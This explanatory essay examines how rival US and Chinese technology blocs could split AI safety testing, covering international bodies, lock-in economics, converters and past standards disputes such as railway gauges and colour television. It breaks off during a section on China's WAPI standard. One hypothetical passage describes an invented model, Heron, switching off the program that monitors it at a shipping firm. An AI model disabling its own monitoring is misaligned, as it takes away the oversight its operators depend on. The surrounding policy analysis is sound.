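# How separate standards in rival technology blocs affect shared AI safety evaluation

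## What can split when rival blocs make their own AI rules and tests

AI safety evaluation means testing AI models for dangerous abilities and unreliable behaviour, usually before release. Government institutes, universities and companies in several countries do this work, and no world body sets the tests. The United States and China, which build most of the strongest models, are writing separate AI rules and setting up separate international organisations. This raises the question of whether a laboratory in Shanghai and one in Maryland that test the same model can use each other's results.

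A standard is a specification that separate parties follow so that their products or measurements fit together, such as the width of a railway track or the way to count errors on an exam. A technology bloc is a group of states and firms that share suppliers, rules and technical standards more with each other than with a rival group. Standards bifurcation occurs when one field ends up with two incompatible sets of standards. AI testing could bifurcate completely or only in part, because a safety test has several parts and each can diverge separately.

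### Four parts that can separate

Heron is a hypothetical model trained by a company in Hangzhou. The company publishes Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Both laboratories want to know whether Heron could help someone make a nerve agent.

The two laboratories start with different questions, so the content of their tests has split. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The Shanghai laboratory has 300 questions in Chinese, some on toxic chemistry and some on political content that the Chinese authorities forbid. The Maryland laboratory has 200 in English, all on chemistry. If Heron scores 30 percent on the first set and 50 percent on the second, nobody can tell from the scores which laboratory found more danger.

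Chinese and Western tests seem to overlap in part. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, reported that Chinese institutions test for outputs the government considers harmful to the national image, but also test whether models could advise users on making dangerous chemicals, much as foreign evaluators do. Some test questions would stay private even if the two governments got on well. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a post by Canada's AI safety institute, which wants evaluators to be open about their methods but to withhold sensitive chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber test sets. Publishing those questions could help attackers, and the questions could leak into the data that developers use to train the next model.

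Even if the two laboratories swap questions and settle on the 200 about chemistry, they still need an evaluation protocol, which is the procedure for running a test, including settings, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and grading. Suppose the Shanghai laboratory gives Heron one attempt at each question, while the Maryland laboratory gives it ten and counts the question as solved if any attempt succeeds. If Heron has a one-in-five chance on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the Shanghai laboratory will report a score of about 20 percent and the Maryland laboratory will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the scores could think the laboratories had tested different models.

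Even if they fix that too and both get 20 percent, an American agency may still reject the Shanghai report because the agency cannot inspect the test logs or because its rules accept results only from named laboratories. Checking and certifying that a product meets a standard is called conformity assessment, and it depends on trust in the tester as much as on the score. Singer and colleagues write that the quality and nature of the Chinese evaluations are sometimes unclear, and such doubts can lead an agency to reject a correct score.

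A shipping firm in Rotterdam then gives Heron control of some software, and Heron switches off the program that is supposed to monitor it. The firm sends a European authority an incident report, a structured account of harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Unless someone passes the report on, perhaps through a direct US–China channel for incidents, the company in Hangzhou may never learn what happened, and neither laboratory will add a test for it.

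Two blocs could use identical test questions and still refuse each other's certificates. They could also share no questions and still warn each other about failures, which requires only that each side can read the other's reports. The parts are not fully independent, because a common procedure does little to make results comparable if the questions differ. A government can still accept a foreign result from an unfamiliar test if it judges that test good enough for its purpose.

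The big powers already agree on many of the broad topics in AI safety, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes. The commentary finds the same four worries in national documents from very different political systems: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. It also finds similar thresholds for which models need scrutiny, with South Korea's rules, a Chinese framework and a US draft bill all drawing the line at or near 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training. Chinese and Western rule-makers both want developers to test models before release and report serious incidents quickly.

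That is real common ground, though the commentary promotes a think tank's proposal for a global compact, which is a reason to emphasize it. The commentary also acknowledges that the legal instruments are often incompatible. In the example, both governments would agree that someone should test Heron for help with nerve agents, but that wouldn't settle a single test question, the number of attempts, or whose report counts.

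### The bodies and who belongs to them

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is the body closest to the daily work of testing. Its ten members do not include China. Governments set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that they renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where Britain became coordinator. The members' evaluators that matter most here are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

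In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, which covers the procedure that gave Heron two such different scores. According to AISI, the document addresses how to choose benchmarks, how to keep settings and scoring comparable between evaluations, how to draw out a model's full ability, and what logs to keep. It builds on an earlier NIST publication, so the group's common procedure has American origins. Chinese laboratories are free to follow the guidance, though they were not represented among the members who agreed on it.

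China's partial counterpart to the foreign institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025. When Singer and colleagues studied it that year, it mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself. Several of its member institutions did, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. An American evaluator who wanted to compare results could therefore talk to CnAISDA but would need test logs from the individual members.

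The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with the UN Secretary-General present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By mid-August there were 38, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first founder to do so. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational, with a focus on building capacity in poorer countries. The agreement aims for AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, but WAICO would need technical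 staff and test methods before it could evaluate AI against those aims.

The main grouping on the American side is Pax Silica, which seven countries launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories of its non-binding declaration by August 2026, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

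A looser group of 35 countries and regions signed a separate text in June 2026, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, or AI Opportunity Statement. The signatories favour "pro-innovation" regulation and joint research and investment, and they will explore exporting "our AI stack" together, meaning the whole package from chips to applications. The short text does not set common safety tests, provide for signatories to recognise one another's results, or bar them from joining other organisations.

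The European Union doesn't fit neatly on either side. It is a third rule-maker, because its AI Act imposes obligations on the most capable general-purpose models. But it is also a member of the Network. According to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June 2026, shortly after adopting a package of measures for its own technological sovereignty.

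| Body | Members in 2026 | Connection with safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| The Network | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Writes guidance on how to run evaluations |
| CnAISDA | Chinese universities, research institutes and ministry bodies | Represents China abroad; some members run tests |
| WAICO | 38 founding signatories, among them China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan | Safety is a stated aim |
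| Pax Silica | About 25 signatories, among them the United States, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the European Union | Supply chains; the declaration calls trustworthy systems essential |
| AI Opportunity Statement | 35 countries and regions | None in the text |

These groups do not have the same members. Canada helps write the Network's testing guidance but is outside Pax Silica, as Bean points out. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* lists India as a Pax Silica member, but India has no seat in the Network. Defining the AI blocs by supply-chain partnerships would therefore give the wrong list of testing partners.

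### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

The US government has considered sharpening the division between blocs. On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes from the draft. The department wrote that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," and called signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment and more than a "membership subscription". The draft doesn't name China, but it makes clear that membership of Pax Silica might be incompatible with membership of a competing initiative.

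Kazakhstan seems to have prompted it. The country joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July, and it is the only one known to have done both. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) attributes this to a long-standing policy of keeping useful relations with several powers at once. Kazakhstan also has bargaining power because it mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025, and uranium of Kazakh origin made up 28 percent of deliveries to American civilian reactor operators that year. Pax Silica needs energy and minerals, so expelling Kazakhstan would deprive the group of something it was founded to secure.

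The State Department apparently has not sent the letter, or at least no public report up to early December 2026 appears to show that it did. The draft carried no sending date, and Reuters could not establish one. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". A week later the Times of Central Asia noted that the text could still change and that the department had not publicly adopted its position. In mid-September RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still described Washington as signalling that a choice might be necessary. The letter is best treated as evidence of what some American officials want, not yet as a rule that applies to 35 countries.

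The Chinese government objected to forcing countries to choose. It set out its own doctrine of "digital sovereignty" in a position paper for a UN meeting in July. According to a passage Stanciuc quotes, each country has the right to "independently choose" its path of technological development. That principle lets a WAICO member use American tests, but it also gives every government a reason to insist on its own.

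Even a stern version of the letter would not change Heron's score. Neither the Opportunity Statement nor WAICO's published aims would stop a Kazakh ministry from reading a report from Maryland alongside one from Shanghai. Pressure to rely on one side's reports would more likely come through purchases. A country that buys its chips, cloud services and models as a package from one side will probably use that side's test reports too. Once its officials have learned to work with those reports, the country may face what economists call lock-in, where switching would cost more than it would gain.

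### The United Nations track

The United States and China still sign some of the same declarations. In February 2026 both signed the New Delhi Declaration, along with the European Union, Britain, Russia and Iran, according to MeriTalk, which reported that "secure and trusted AI" is one of the declaration's seven pillars. The declaration is non-binding and too broad to settle much about tests.

The United Nations has set up two bodies with a more specific focus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026. Its forty experts serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. They published a preliminary report on 1 July that covered seven areas, from the science of AI to its management and reliability. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report centres on the problem that policymakers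 need evidence to govern AI well, but clear evidence may arrive too late to use. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart, a forum for all 193 member states. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and its second meeting is set for May 2027 in New York, according to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

Opening the Geneva meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that "safety travels with the technology" if governments agree on methods for testing AI, gauging its risks and deciding who is responsible, but that a patchwork of differing rules "protects no one" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The second claim is too strong, because an AI system is safer if two laboratories have tested it by incompatible methods than if nobody has tested it. The first is more interesting because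 it treats a shared test as something that moves with a product across borders, much as a certificate does.

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and to back it with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also asked for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) gives agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight as a possible starting point. The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common methods to evaluate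 and verify risks.

This is the most complete current proposal, since it covers testing procedures, the oversight that might make results acceptable, and the reporting of failures. It is still only a proposal. The panel can give governments the same evidence and the Dialogue can give them a place to debate, but neither obliges a US agency to accept a Chinese certificate.

### How far chips and models have divided

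The technology has split unevenly. Chips have split the most because of government policy. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Pax Silica encourages its members to coordinate export controls. Chinese developers increasingly use chips from domestic makers such as Huawei. A laboratory can still test a model on different hardware from the developer's, so separate chips do not by themselves lead to separate tests.

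Models have split less. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, like the invented Heron, and Western companies and researchers use them widely. The strongest American models are mostly proprietary, and their developers decide who may use them. Access to the Chinese models could narrow too. Beijing has considered limiting their use overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), a brief second-hand account.

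The Maryland laboratory can download an open-weight Chinese model and run any test on it without permission from anyone in China, but the Shanghai laboratory can examine a closed American model only through the access its developer allows, and cannot see the weights. If the Chinese government did restrict the country's open models, the Maryland laboratory would lose that advantage for new releases but keep the copies it had already downloaded.

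## Why competing standards merge, split or become locked in

For about forty years, economists have studied why people who would all gain from sharing one standard sometimes end up with two, or all keep one that nobody would choose today. AI evaluators face a similar problem. The economists' usual examples are keyboards, railways and video recorders, and the main works do not discuss AI tests. Some of the reasoning still applies to these tests, but some depends on costs that testing software mostly doesn't have.

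A network effect is the benefit each user of a standard gets when others use it too. For example, speakers of a language have more people to talk to when others learn it. Switching costs, such as the retraining a typist needs after changing keyboards, don't depend on how many others use the standard. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys both and describes how they can tie users to an early choice. This lock-in can last even if another standard is better.

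### How a small early lead can become permanent

The best-known model of lock-in comes from the economist Brian Arthur, whose *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the most efficient. An early version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), uses the example of an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and there is no rule about which side to drive on. Drivers pick either side at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it, even if it is not the better side.

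The full model adds adopters with different preferences. Suppose new AI laboratories open one at a time, and each must choose test A or test B and stay with it. Half of them work in English and prefer A, half work in Chinese and prefer B, and they open in random order. Each laboratory also gains r for every earlier laboratory that chose the same test, because the two can compare results.

If x laboratories already use A and y use B, an English-language newcomer gets a + r·x from test A and b + r·y from test B. Here a and b are what the tests are worth to it before any comparison, and a is larger than b. The newcomer abandons its own preference when b + r·y is greater than a + r·x, which rearranges to:

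y − x > (a − b) / r

The left side is B's lead, and the right side is the preference gap divided by the gain per earlier user. As an illustration, if a is 10, b is 6 and r is 0.5, the gap is 4, so the newcomer chooses B when B's lead is above 8. If 10 laboratories use A and 19 use B, A is worth 15 to the newcomer and B is worth 15.5.

Until one test gets that far ahead, every laboratory picks the test it prefers, and the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability at each arrival. If the Chinese-language laboratories have an equally strong preference for B, each test has an even chance of winning, and it takes an average of 81 arrivals for one to get nine ahead, after which every laboratory picks the leader. If the Chinese-language laboratories prefer B by only 2, A needs a lead of just 5 to win them over, and its chance of taking the whole market rises to 9 in 14, or about 64 percent.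 An observer who knew every laboratory's preferences but not the order of their arrival could calculate these odds but not predict which test would win.

Small incentives stop working soon after that point. When A is nine ahead, a laboratory that prefers B gains only 0.5 by choosing A, so a subsidy of 1 for choosing B could still change its decision. When A is thirty ahead, the laboratory gains 11, and the same subsidy is too small to matter. A government that dislikes the result therefore needs to act early, when it knows least about which test is better.

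Arthur simplified the problem by assuming that nobody can wait, nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, and only past choices matter. Users of a standard usually also care about what others will choose later. Arthur thought this would generally strengthen the tendency towards a single winner, because the belief that one standard will prevail can make it prevail, even if that belief is poorly founded.

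Two competing technologies can both keep a share if the gain from extra users levels off, so that the fortieth user adds almost nothing. A lead may then never grow valuable enough to overcome people's preferences. Some technologies also get worse with use. For example, the best sites for hydroelectric dams are used first, so each further dam costs more. When this happens, newcomers tend to choose whichever option has fallen behind. Whether safety tests converge on one standard therefore depends partly on which of these patterns they follow.

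### The dispute over QWERTY

Arthur's model proves that lock-in to a poor standard is possible, and economists have argued ever since about how often it happens. Much of the argument concerns the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur recounts that in 1873 the inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the letters so that the type bars for most words came up from different directions and jammed less. Remington built about a thousand of the machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout and schools taught it.

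David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that historical accidents played a large part in QWERTY's dominance, such as an especially good typist who happened to use it winning a prominent contest. David also pointed to three conditions that made its early lead last. Typists' skills had to match their keyboards, the common layout became cheaper to teach as it spread, and trained typists could not easily switch to another layout. On this account, QWERTY remained dominant even after the better Dvorak layout appeared in the 1930s.

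Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the typing experiments in *The Fable of the Keys* and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Arthur had repeated a report that Dvorak was 35 percent faster, but Liebowitz and Margolis thought the evidence was weak or pointed to a difference of perhaps a few percent. Their objection applies to other standards too. A standard that people find hard to leave is a failure only if a better one was available and worth the cost of switching, and economists who describe lock-in rarely show both.

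Farrell and Klemperer accept that the difference in speed is small but argue that it still implies a network effect. New typists have nothing to unlearn, so they should choose Dvorak if it is even slightly faster, yet they choose QWERTY. If typing takes up a fifth of their working time and QWERTY is 5 percent slower, they give up 1 percent of their productivity, so sharing the common layout must be worth at least 1 percent of their earnings to them. Most people would have guessed that the network effect for keyboards was close to zero, since typists mostly use their own machine or their employer's.

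Farrell and Klemperer doubt that QWERTY is the best layout because languages differ, and a single arrangement with minor changes would have to be close to ideal for nearly every one. But Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, found that the national variants were highly efficient adaptations to local needs, which makes the coincidence less strange. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, called his critics' way of classifying such cases misleading for policy. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David added that the theory's policy lessons are subtler than the critics had presumed.

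Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about typing speed, and the case for large losses from QWERTY is weak. There is much better evidence that people will stay with a common standard even when leaving it looks easy, and this matters more for AI safety evaluation. If most of the world's laboratories used one safety test for twenty years, that would be poor evidence either that it was the best test or that it was a bad one.

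### When two blocs choose for many users at once

In Arthur's model, adopters choose one by one, but a government can choose for all of a country's laboratories together, and similar arithmetic applies. Suppose a bloc can either keep its own standard or adopt one that m users in the other bloc already have. Its own standard has an extra value v for each of its users, perhaps because it is in their language or covers the risks that their government worries about. Switching would let each of them compare results with all the foreign users, which is worth r·m. Because the bloc's members move together, they can compare results with one another either way, so their number doesn't affect the choice. The bloc keeps its standard if v is greater than r·m.

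A converter changes the sum. This is a device, formula or procedure that lets two standards work together without merging them, such as a plug adapter or a statistical formula that translates scores from one test into scores on another. Let q be its quality, from 0 for a useless converter to 1 for a perfect one. The bloc can now get a share q of the foreign network's benefits without switching, so switching would add only the rest. It keeps its own standard when:

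v > r · m · (1 − q)

In this example, r is 0.1, m is 40 and v is 3, again only for illustration. Without a converter, the bloc gains 4 and loses 3 by switching, so it switches and the standards merge. With a converter of quality 0.5, it would gain only 2 by switching, so it keeps its own standard. Any converter with a quality above 0.25 preserves the split.

The bloc is better off with the converter, but the foreign users may not be, because they would also have gained from a merger. The figures below assume that the deciding bloc has 30 users and leave out any value common to both standards.

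| What the bloc of 30 does | Value to each of its users | Value to each of the 40 foreign users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the foreign standard | 7 | 7 | 490 |
| Keeps its own, without a converter | 6 | 4 | 340 |
| Keeps its own, with a converter of quality 0.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 460 |

The converter raises the home users from 7 to 8 and lowers the foreign users from 7 to 5.5, so the total falls by 30. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, reached a similar conclusion with a proper market model. They found that markets without converters are often inefficient, but that making converters available can make things worse.

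Converters can still benefit rival blocs. The loss in the example arises because the bloc would otherwise have merged. If its extra value were 5 instead of 3, it would keep its own standard with or without a converter, and the converter would then help everyone, raising home users from 8 to 10 and foreign users from 4 to 5.5. The United States and China look much more like this second case. Both governments have strong reasons of their own to control tests that touch on weapons and political speech, so they would probably keep separate standards even without a converter.

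Other models of converters give different results. *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, a study of information technology markets, reports a more favorable result than Farrell and Saloner. Unless network effects are very large, an established firm and a newcomer agree to offer converters cheaply, and society sometimes gains as well. In *Modeling the Dynamics of Network Technology Adoption and the Role of Converters*, Sen, Jin and colleagues found that users may never settle into a stable pattern of adoption when converters are available, although they always do without converters. These results depend on who supplies the converter and how users respond to it, so they don't apply directly to governments.

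The advice about sabotage probably does transfer to AI tests. Farrell and Saloner found that a firm may have an incentive to make conversion costly when it is the only supplier of a technology. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) gives the example of Atari, which built a converter so that its customers could play games written for the rival Nintendo console. Nintendo blocked it by asserting intellectual property rights in an encryption chip inside each game. A firm can also let a converter work badly, as can happen when someone opens a document in a different word processor. An evaluator could obstruct conversion between AI tests by refusing to share the few questions that a conversion formula needs, or by changing its test settings often and without notice.

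### Thirteen thousand miles of track in two days

American railways in the 1880s could already move cars between tracks of different widths, but they merged their standards anyway. Most track was 4 feet 8.5 inches wide, but about three-quarters of the mileage in the South was 5 feet wide. Where the two met, crews used steam hoists to lift each car off its wheeled undercarriage and set it down on another of the right width. Changing one car took a few minutes, and a full train took much longer. Cars on swapped undercarriages had to run slowly and could tip over on curves. One southern railway spent $33,355 on these exchanges in 1885, equal to 21 percent of its net income, according to *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019).

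On 31 May and 1 June 1886, the southern railways stopped their trains while hired workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The new width of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the northern one for trains to run straight through. The work probably cost at least $1.2 million, or about $31 million in 2019 dollars.

The formula explains why a converter that had been good enough for years became inadequate. Trade between South and North grew quickly after the Civil War, and so did the cost of delays at the border. In the example with a converter of quality 0.5, the smaller bloc keeps its standard when there are 40 foreign users but gives it up when there are more than 60. An imperfect converter can therefore preserve a split while there is little traffic across it but fail to do so once traffic grows.

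The railways still had to act together. Gross shows why with a model of two southern lines, one at the border and one further south. If the border line converted alone, the break would only move south to where the two lines met. If the line further south converted alone, freight would cross two breaks instead of one. Each line therefore needed to know that the other would convert at the same time. Two large railways that connected the South with the Midwest had converted alone, in 1881 and 1885, presumably because the places they served directly were enough to make conversion profitable. This increased the pressure on the others.

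A cartel that fixed freight prices, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, let the remaining railways change their track width together. Its members discussed the problem at their convention in July 1885 and settled the date and the new width the following February. The cartel also kept prices up, which let the railways recover the cost of the work. Competition would have forced them to pass on their savings as lower prices. Gross thinks the change might have come eventually without a cartel, though perhaps later, more slowly and on a smaller scale.

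Gross measured the effect of the change using the cartel's records for 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities. Some freight went all the way by rail, and some avoided the break in track width by going part of the way by steamship. On the shorter routes, the all-rail share rose from 40 to 56 percent. On the longer routes, it fell from 23 to 19 percent, which could be due to chance. This makes sense because the exchange at the border cost the same for every journey, so it made up more of the cost of a short one.

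Freight moved from ships to trains, but total shipments didn't grow faster on the routes that had gained most, and prices hardly changed. Most of the gain seems to have gone to the railways. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville and Nashville, the largest southern railway by mileage, had outperformed the market by 17 percentage points. The records stop in 1890, so customers could have benefited later. Evidently a common standard can work as intended while its sponsors keep most of the benefit. The same could happen with AI tests if a shared test cut developers' costs and they did no further safety work with the savings.

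No cartel can set a date for the United States and China to adopt a common standard. Farrell and Simcoe discuss other ways rivals can settle on one. They can compete for users until one standard wins, negotiate in a committee, or follow someone powerful enough to impose a choice. Earlier theory suggests that committees reach a common standard more often than open competition does, but more slowly. Nobody can currently impose a test on both countries, and competition for users could leave each country's standard dominant at home, so negotiation is the realistic way to reach a common test.

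Negotiators get stuck when each party prefers its own design. Farrell and Simcoe describe two remedies that seem useful for evaluation. A committee can start before the parties have invested heavily in rival designs, or it can agree on a partial framework that covers only the points where they can compromise and makes later conversion easier. For the invented model Heron, the laboratories in Shanghai and Maryland could keep their own questions but agree that every report must state the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget. From those details alone, a reader could see why one laboratory got 20 percent and the other 89.

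### What could lock in an AI test

The main network effect in AI evaluation is comparability. If the Shanghai laboratory adopts Maryland's 200 chemistry questions, it can compare Heron's score with those of every model that Maryland has tested the same way. Each additional laboratory that uses the questions adds more results and may find more mistakes in the questions.

This gain probably levels off sooner than it does for telephones or railways. A laboratory that wants to know whether Heron is unusually dangerous needs scores for perhaps a dozen well-understood models, and a hundredth model would add little. A public test can also lose value as it spreads, because developers have more reason to train for it and its questions are more likely to leak into training data. In Arthur's terms, a popular test is then a little like hydroelectric power, and newcomers gain some advantage by choosing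 a less common one. So comparability alone seems unlikely to lead every laboratory in the world to use a single set of questions.

Switching costs are a stronger reason to expect lock-in, and the largest may be the need to change the law. If a regulation names a particular test, a developer who uses a better one gets a scientifically sound result that doesn't count legally until someone amends the regulation. Officials also get used to the existing test's reports, and companies write contracts that refer to particular scores.

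Private test sets also make it harder to switch standards. An evaluator that has run the same secret questions on every major model for three years can see how fast dangerous abilities are growing. If it changes to a new set, it has to retest the old models to preserve that record, and developers may have withdrawn some of them. Secrecy also stops a test from spreading the way QWERTY did, since outsiders can't adopt questions they aren't allowed to see. Secrecy therefore tends to preserve two separate systems even when one has better questions.

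Staff also need training to switch standards. Evaluators learn which tools to give a model, how to tell a real failure from a software fault, and how to grade a partly correct answer. Much of this knowledge carries over to a new test, but a chemist who has graded a thousand answers under one set of rules will need time to apply another consistently.

The tests themselves, however, are mostly software. A laboratory can copy a file of questions in seconds, while the southern railways had to move 13,000 miles of rail. But an easy technical change doesn't guarantee that people will switch. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a person can reprogram a computer keyboard to another layout, yet very few users have found it worthwhile. The hard part is changing how people type, and for AI tests it is changing laws, records and staff.

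AI tests become obsolete much faster than keyboard layouts. Once the strongest models answer nearly every question correctly, a test no longer distinguishes between them and evaluators need another. Each time they replace a test, a rival that was passed over before can compete again. Lock-in is therefore likely to last longest in the things that carry over from one test to the next, such as the rules for running a test, the format of the logs and the list of laboratories whose reports an agency accepts.

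Farrell and Klemperer generally favour policies that make standards compatible, but they don't think governments should always hurry to impose a single standard. The case for a mandate is strongest where little technical progress is likely, as with weights and measures or which side of the road to drive on. In AI evaluation, much more technical progress is likely. If two blocs wrote a common test into law this year, they might well be stuck with a poor one, so some variety in the questions, with agreed rules for reporting results, looks safer for now.

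### Using both standards, and demands to choose

A laboratory can sometimes use or comply with two rival standards at once, which is called multi-homing. Most shops do this by accepting several brands of payment card, so a customer can carry any of the common ones without worrying about which will win. Farrell and Klemperer observe that multi-homing weakens network effects for this reason. It also helped the DVD player succeed, because many households were willing to own one alongside their old video recorder.

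Multi-homing looks very attractive in the two-bloc example. Suppose each home user runs the foreign test as well as its own, at an extra cost of 1. It keeps the extra value of 3 and gets 7 from being able to compare results with all 70 users, so it ends up with 9 after the cost. The foreign users get 7 each, as in a full merger, and the total is 550, higher than any figure in the table. Even without a converter, the home bloc would do better to run both tests than to switch, as long as the second test cost less than 3.

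The actual cost may often be that low for software tests. Running 200 more chemistry questions on Heron takes some computing and a few days of a specialist's time. Tests in which experts must supervise a model through long tasks cost more, and a small institute might not manage two of them. A laboratory also can't run both sides' tests if the other side won't release its questions.

An exclusivity demand prevents multi-homing by making a user who could have had both standards give one up. In the example, a ban on using both would leave each home user worse off by 1 if a converter was available and by 2 if it was not. Exclusive contracts are a familiar worry in markets with network effects, where Farrell and Klemperer think they may be especially harmful. Users who must choose one standard tend to join the one they expect others to join, so a sponsor with an early lead can use exclusivity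 to make that lead permanent even if its standard is worse.

The State Department's draft letter is a demand of this kind, although it concerns membership of organisations, not tests. A government would need a narrower rule to split evaluation. An American agency could refuse reports from any laboratory that also works for Chinese regulators, or China could forbid its laboratories to run foreign tests or send their logs abroad. Such rules would most hurt countries that deal with both sides, such as Kazakhstan, because a laboratory there could otherwise run both sides' tests for little more than the cost of one.

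## How earlier standards disputes between states ended

Governments have often fought over technical standards, usually for some mix of money and security. Four disputes, over colour television, wireless security, mobile phones and computer networks, ended differently, and only the television split lasted as long as the technology. In a fifth episode, American restrictions on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei kept some American engineers silent in the meetings where both countries write common standards.

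### Colour television

The United States had been broadcasting in colour since 1953 with a system called NTSC. A colour broadcast carries a brightness picture and two colour signals. NTSC sends both colour signals on a single wave, and the television determines each hue from the wave's timing, or phase. If the phase shifts during transmission, every hue changes and faces can turn green.

European engineers developed two ways to deal with NTSC's hue errors. PAL, which Walter Bruch developed at Telefunken in West Germany, reverses one of the two colour signals on every second line of the picture, so that errors on neighbouring lines cancel. A phase error of 20 degrees, which would visibly change the hues in NTSC, leaves them unchanged in PAL and weakens the colour by 1 − cos 20°, or about 6 percent. SECAM, which the French engineer Henri de France patented in 1956, sends only one colour signal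 with each line, and the television stores it until the other arrives with the next line.

Either of the two colour television systems, PAL or SECAM, would have served the whole of Europe. The French government wanted SECAM because it would bring work and royalties to French firms. In March 1965, days before an international meeting in Vienna meant to choose one system for Europe, the Soviet Union agreed with France to use SECAM too. Soviet leaders apparently wanted closer ties with a NATO member that was quarrelling with Washington, and French help in building a colour television industry. Delegates failed to agree in Vienna, and again at a conference in Oslo the next year. In 1967 West Germany and Britain began colour broadcasts in PAL, and France and the Soviet Union began theirs in SECAM.

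East Germany followed Moscow in adopting SECAM, so its viewers saw West German colour programmes in black and white unless they had an extra decoder. Some people have suspected that this was intended. If so, SECAM was a poor barrier, since viewers could still watch the programmes, including the news.

The split between PAL and SECAM lasted because it was easy to work around. PAL and SECAM pictures in Europe both had 625 lines and 25 frames a second, so a converter only had to decode the colour and encode it again. Many studios in SECAM countries worked in PAL and converted just before transmission. American programmes were much harder to convert because they had 525 lines and about 30 frames a second, so a converter had to create the missing lines and drop frames without making movement jerky.

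In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began requiring new colour sets to receive PAL as well, and dual-standard sets later became normal in France too. Digital broadcasting eventually made all three colour systems obsolete, but countries again failed to agree on one standard and adopted four main ones, including a Chinese one.

### China's wireless security standard

The dispute over WAPI, a Chinese security standard for wireless networks, is the closest of the four to AI evaluation because it concerned a security requirement. Early Wi-Fi encryption had serious flaws, and in 2001 China's Ministry of Information Industry formed a group of research institutes and companies to design something better (Gao, 2008, *WAPI*). WAPI used a different method of encryption and a central server that checked the identity of both the user and the access point.

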